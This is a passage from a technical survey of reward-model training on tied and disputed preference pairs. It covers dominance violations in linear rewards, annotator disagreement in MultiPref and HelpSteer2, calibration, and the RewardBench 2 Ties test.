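Ties don't stop a linear reward from learning the strict pairs in the training set if some set of weights ranks all of those pairs correctly and gives every tied pair a margin of exactly zero. Scaling up these weights leaves the ties at zero and shrinks the loss on the strict pairs towards zero, so the total loss approaches its lowest possible value, which is $\log 2$ for each tie with a half label. Any weights that reverse a strict pair have a total loss at least $\log 2$ higher than that. Training that gets close enough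 to the minimum therefore ranks every strict pair correctly, however rare it is.

Tie training can meet this condition by giving spurious features zero weight, as long as the causal features can rank the strict pairs. This is why Moya and colleagues need to assume that spurious features don't affect people's preferences. Ties between criteria meet the condition only if one set of exchange rates fits all the ties and also ranks the strict pairs correctly. Labeling every incomparable pair as a tie doesn't ensure this.

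A dominating response can still score higher when the condition fails. With two criteria, half labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of the criteria, both fitted weights are always positive if the training data includes responses that are better on both. Suppose the weight on helpfulness were positive and the weight on safety negative. In a strict pair, the winner is at least as safe as the loser, so the label never pushes the safety weight down. In a tie, the more helpful response would score higher, and closing that gap also pushes the safety weight up. These weights therefore can't be the best fit, and the same argument rules out the reverse. Two negative weights would fit worse than two zeros. The counterexample of Ge and colleagues also has two criteria, but its disputed labels split two to one instead of evenly.

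With three criteria, half labels alone can make the learned reward rank a response below one it dominates. In the following comparisons, the numbers show the first response's lead on each criterion.

| Label | Helpfulness | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Tie | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| First response wins | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| First response wins | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Both ties have a zero margin only if the weights are in the ratio 3 to −1 to 2, so either safety or both of the other criteria must have negative weight. Suppose the ties are common enough to hold the weights to this ratio, and the third comparison appears ten times as often as the fourth. The best fit then gives safety a weight of about −0.85, and the model predicts that the safer response in the last row wins only 30% of the time, although the two responses are equal on the other two criteria. This happens even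 though each label follows the dominance rule, because the ties imply exchange rates between the criteria that no one would choose.

### Reversals in fitted rewards

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often linear rewards reverse agreed preferences in real data. They used rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 questions, used a small text encoder to convert the 2,000 statements into 768 features each, and fitted one linear reward to all of them.

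The researchers compared Bradley–Terry training with their own method, which adds a separate correction to each statement's linear score. The method minimizes the total size of the corrections plus a penalty for comparisons that the linear part doesn't get right alone. The corrections can't carry over to new responses, so they tested only the linear part.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
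|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Linear reward fitted with corrections | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The same five people ranked every statement in a group against the other three. With unrestricted scores, Bradley–Terry training would therefore have ranked every unanimous pair correctly. The 2.24% must come from sharing one set of weights across all the questions, or from training that stopped short of the best fit. The second row shows that much better linear weights existed for these comparisons. But the researchers counted reversals on the comparisons they used for fitting, so the results don't show which method would rank new statements better.

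The experiment also used a fixed text encoder. Halpern and colleagues point out that a linear model is a simplification, because many reward models train their features along with the final layer. Trained features could separate R from R′ more clearly. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that violations can still occur in deeper networks and in transformers, but they haven't proved it. None of these researchers tested a full-size reward model for dominance violations. A direct test would collect pairs in which one response is better on every criterion and count how often the reward model prefers the other.

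## How trained reward models score tied and disputed pairs

A target probability of 0.5 can mean either that everyone found two responses equally good or that people disagreed about which was better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) measured how trained reward models score both kinds of pair.

### Why annotators disagree

Most public preference datasets have one label per pair, either because only one person judged the pair or because the developers merged several judgments. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could declare a tie, or call one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated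 a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all their judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair.

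| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
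| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. This complicates the case for tie training, because length is the usual example of a feature that doesn't affect preferences. These annotators did care about length, but they wanted different amounts of it. Equal scores for a long answer and a short one may suit the average reader but be wrong for many individuals.

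The table also includes conflicts like the one over the wasp nest. In one, a MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other listed methods.

### How strongly the models favor one response

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models based on Llama 3 8B on a single majority label for each pair, and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. In the second method, a pair that split four annotators evenly appeared twice with A as the winner and twice with B. This makes it a large test of contradictory labels, although the contradictions came from disagreement between annotators, not from a rule for relabeling ties.

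The study doesn't specify how annotators' ties were handled in Bradley–Terry training. A related baseline ignored ties. If the main models' training also ignored them, a pair with three votes for a tie and one for A would have entered the training set as a plain win for A.

For each held-out pair, the researchers recorded the reward model's predicted probability that the response it scored higher would be preferred. The table shows the averages. An agreed preference is a pair where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie is one where most annotators declared a tie.

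| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

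The models treated agreed ties differently from agreed preferences, but they still favored one response in a typical tie. Favoring one may be partly justified in HelpSteer2, where a tie means only that the two responses got the same rating. Wang and colleagues found that annotators who compare such responses directly often prefer one of them.

The models hardly distinguished diverging pairs from agreed preferences. With majority labels, the MultiPref model was slightly more confident about diverging pairs (0.798) than about agreed preferences (0.786). It was most confident when some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. This may be because annotators usually disagree that strongly only when the two responses are very different, and a reward model tends to give such responses different scores.

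Training on every label lowered all the averages. Converting the MultiPref averages back into margins shows how evenly it did so.

| MultiPref pairs | Margin, majority labels | Margin, all labels | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 1.30 | 0.70 | 54% |
| Agreed ties | 0.68 | 0.32 | 48% |
| Diverging | 1.37 | 0.68 | 49% |

These margins are approximate because they were calculated from the average probabilities rather than by averaging the margins of individual pairs. They suggest that the contradictory labels roughly halved every margin, not just those for disputed pairs. In HelpSteer2 the reduction was smaller and a little more concentrated on ties and disputed pairs, at 15% for agreed preferences, 26% for agreed ties and 22% for diverging pairs.

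This is to be expected for held-out pairs. Training on opposite labels pushes the margin of the labeled pair toward zero, but it improves scoring on new pairs only if the model learns which kinds of difference people disagree about. If the model instead learns that labels are unreliable in general, it will give smaller margins to all pairs.

Lower confidence is still an improvement if the model was overconfident. One way to check this is to compare the average probability the model assigns to the response it favors with how often annotators preferred that response.

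| Reward model | Average probability for the favored response | Agreement with annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 76.2% | 66.3% |
| MultiPref, all labels | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 72.5% | 68.3% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 68.8% | 67.8% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about ten points too confident, while the confidence of the one trained on all labels was almost exactly right on average. The comparison is rough because the agreement figures come from a later version of the study and may leave out ties, but it fits the theory, in which opposing labels give each pair a finite best margin. Training on all labels lowered agreement slightly, by 1.5 points on MultiPref and half a point on HelpSteer2.

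### Finding the disputed pairs

A model can have the right confidence on average and still fail to identify the pairs that people dispute. Zhang and colleagues tested this ability by treating a small margin as a prediction of disagreement. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

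On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, it scored 0.482 with majority labels and 0.489 with all labels. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a much larger public reward model, scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so it tended to give disputed pairs larger margins. Selecting pairs with small margins would not have identified the disputed pairs in any of these cases. Distributional reward models did better, scoring up to 0.648.

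This result matters for developers who want to find ties automatically. Chen and colleagues, for example, treated the pairs with the smallest margins as ties in their summarization experiment. This method may find pairs of similar responses, but a disputed pair of very different responses would usually have too large a margin to be selected.

AI judges have a similar weakness. The researchers gave the same pairs to a language model that could name a winner or declare a tie, and counted how often it named a winner.

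| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge declared a tie in 57% of the agreed ties but only 26% of the diverging pairs. A pipeline that used this judge would label many disputed pairs as strict preferences, and its rule for ties would never apply to them. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a potentially harmful prompt and the other refused, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The labels would then contain a consistent trade-off between helpfulness and safety that the annotators didn't share.

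### Random spread and systematic bias

The favored response is whichever one the reward model scores higher, so its probability can't fall below 0.5. An average of 0.66 on agreed ties therefore doesn't show that the model tends to score any particular kind of response higher.

If the margins on tied pairs follow a normal distribution centered on zero, a standard deviation of 0.92 would produce an average of 0.66, even if the model has no consistent preference. The average would also be 0.66 if the model favored the longer response in every tie by a margin of 0.68. For the model trained on all labels, an average of 0.58 could come from a standard deviation of 0.41 or a constant margin of 0.32.

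To tell these cases apart, one can put the responses in an order that doesn't depend on their scores, such as longer first, and keep the sign of each margin. If $d$ is the longer response's lead, then

$$\text{average of } d^2 = (\text{average of } d)^2 + \text{variance of } d.$$

The first term on the right measures the model's bias towards longer responses, and the second measures the spread around that bias. The responses in each pair have to be ordered by length, because a random order makes the average close to zero even when the model always favors the longer response. The calculation also has to be repeated for each suspected feature, since some of what looks like random spread may be a bias towards something else, such as formatting.

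If the reward model favors length on every prompt, reinforcement learning can teach the language model to write longer answers everywhere. If there is no pattern across prompts in which answer scores higher, training may still favor an arbitrary answer to each prompt, but the language model has no general habit to learn.

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a signed measure of this kind to look for a different bias, ordering the responses by which language model wrote them. For 805 prompts, they compared the average probability a reward model gave to one language model's answers being preferred over another's with the win rate expected from the two models' Chatbot Arena ratings, where a tie counts as half a win. The mismatch degree is the difference divided by the larger of the two models' expected win rates.

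The pair of language models with the highest mismatch was GPT-4o mini and a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had already been trained on preferences. Their mismatch was between 0.51 and 0.64 for four reward models and 0.16 for a fifth. If people preferred the Gemma model's answers 45% of the time, for instance, a mismatch of 0.64 in its favor would mean that the reward model predicted they would prefer them about 80% of the time. Random spread can't explain a difference this large across hundreds of prompts.

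To correct the bias, the researchers added a constant to the scores of one model's answers, chosen so that the predicted win rate matched people's votes. They used the adjusted scores to label new pairs and trained the reward model further on those labels. This raised one Skywork reward model's chat accuracy on a separate benchmark from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after the same training without the adjustment. The reward model with the smallest mismatch became slightly less accurate on average.

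Adding a constant removes an average lead but doesn't change the spread around it. The method also works from overall win rates, so it can't show whether people found a particular pair of answers equal. Zhu and colleagues note that reward models rarely produce exact ties unless the responses are identical, so some margin on any individual tie is normal, and its size should be compared with the margins on real differences in quality.

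### Equally correct answers in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a six-part benchmark for reward models, includes a test built around that comparison. The test, called Ties, has 102 prompts, each with several equally correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score for this part combines two requirements:

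- Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
- The gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a reward model scores "red" 4, "green" 3.5 and "brown" 1. It meets both requirements, because the correct answers, "red" and "green", differ by 0.5, and "green" scores 2.5 above "brown", the wrong answer. If "green" scored 2 instead, the model would still score both correct answers above "brown", but it would fail the second requirement because the gap between "red" and "green" would be larger than the gap between "green" and "brown".

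The following results are from the benchmark's release in 2025, so the models are no longer current. The average covers all six parts.

| Model | Average | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B (AI judge) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| PGRM, from Databricks | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Malik and colleagues' reward model, 70B | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (AI judge) | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
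| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI judge) | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Malik and colleagues' reward model, 8B | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 67.7 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average but was well behind the leaders on Ties. Larger models seem to do better on Ties. Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored about 12 points higher than their 8-billion-parameter one, and the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models differed by more than 13 points. A model has to identify the correct answers before it can score them equally, and larger models usually store more knowledge.

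Of the two Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the second was trained on data that had passed through filters that would turn a pair labeled both ways into a strict preference. It still scored seven points higher on Ties than the first version, though its average on the other five parts rose by almost twelve points. A reward model can apparently learn to score correct answers similarly without many explicit ties, if it learns from strict pairs to reward correctness. The two versions differ in too many ways to show whether keeping the ties would have worked better.

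A model can pass this test without predicting a 50% preference between two correct answers. Both requirements only compare scores and gaps with one another, so multiplying all the model's scores by ten wouldn't change the result. In the example above, that would increase red's margin over green from 0.5 to 5, and its predicted chance of beating green from 62% to 99%.

All the ties in this part are also of the "Canberra" kind. The answers are equally correct, and neither does worse on one criterion to do better on another. A high score is evidence that a reward model can score equal answers fairly evenly, but it doesn't show how the model would score the two answers about the wasp nest.

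### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. Across many pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, judges should prefer that response about 70% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* is one of several recent proposals motivated by the complaint that ordinary reward scores are not calibrated.

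The method in that 2026 paper predicts a probability for each possible rating instead of a single score.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2. In five of the benchmark's six parts, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The researchers used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists, to convert the four scores into the probability that each response is the best. They grouped these probabilities into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and compared the average prediction in each range with how often the response was correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each range.

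Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Calibration was most closely related to accuracy on the parts about safety and staying on topic, and least closely on math and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy in math because a small error can make a whole answer wrong.

They left out the Ties part because its prompts can have more than four responses, including several correct ones. Their method relies on the probability that a response is the single best one, which has no correct value when "red" and "green" are equally correct.

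The remaining questions have little bearing on ties, because the correct response is always the preferred one. A model that ranks every response correctly would get the lowest calibration error by making its margins as large as possible, but large margins are overconfident when two responses are equally good. A developer who rescaled the scores to improve calibration on this benchmark could therefore make the model more overconfident about ties.

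A calibration test for ties needs several judgments of each pair, which MultiPref has. Even then, good calibration wouldn't show that a model can tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. Suppose a model gives its favored response a 75% chance of winning in each of 200 pairs. Every judge agrees with the model on 100 pairs, and the judges split evenly on the other 100. The favored response wins 75% of all judgments, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though its prediction is off by 25 points on every pair. Similarly, the MultiPref model trained on all labels had about the right average confidence, but its confidence was nearly the same for agreed preferences (0.669) and diverging pairs (0.663).

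### The missing experiment

None of these studies took pairs in which each response wins on a different criterion, entered each pair twice with opposite preference labels, and measured the resulting reward model's margins, calibration or ranking errors. The available evidence comes from experiments that each differ from this design in some important way.

The video experiment by Cheng and colleagues is similar in one way, because its ties came from a weighted total of three criteria and could hide a conflict between them. They report that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable margins, and that their tie formula keeps those margins near zero. With their settings, the formula pulls a small margin on a tied pair towards zero about 11% harder than a half label would. Half labels might therefore have a similar effect on the tied pairs, although the formula for a win also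 differs. But small margins on these ties wouldn't show that the model had learned a sensible trade-off between motion and visual quality, because it could still weigh the two wrongly on other pairs.

Guo and colleagues also derived their UltraFeedback ties from a weighted total, and their tie formula was almost equivalent to two-way labels. Their small gain in accuracy suggests such labels don't much harm a model's judgment of strict pairs. However, they trained language models directly and didn't report separate results for ties with equal ratings and ties with offsetting ones. The hotel experiment is less relevant because its ties didn't involve a conflict between criteria.

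The missing experiment might not require new annotations. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both include judgments of separate aspects of each response, so researchers could select the pairs whose aspects conflict. They could then train the same reward model four times, with those pairs discarded, given a label of one half, included twice at full weight (once with each response as the winner), or assigned a random winner. A fifth version could train on an equal number of ties between responses that match on every aspect, to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of ties in general.

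A useful test would score held-out groups of three responses in which one response dominates another and the third is incomparable to both. The share of groups in which the dominated response scores higher than the one that dominates it would show how often the labels had reversed a clear preference. In the incomparable pairs, the safer response's score minus the other's would show how the model had learned to trade safety against other qualities, and how much that tradeoff varied from prompt to prompt. Testing for transitivity would add nothing, because a model that gives each response a single score always ranks them transitively.
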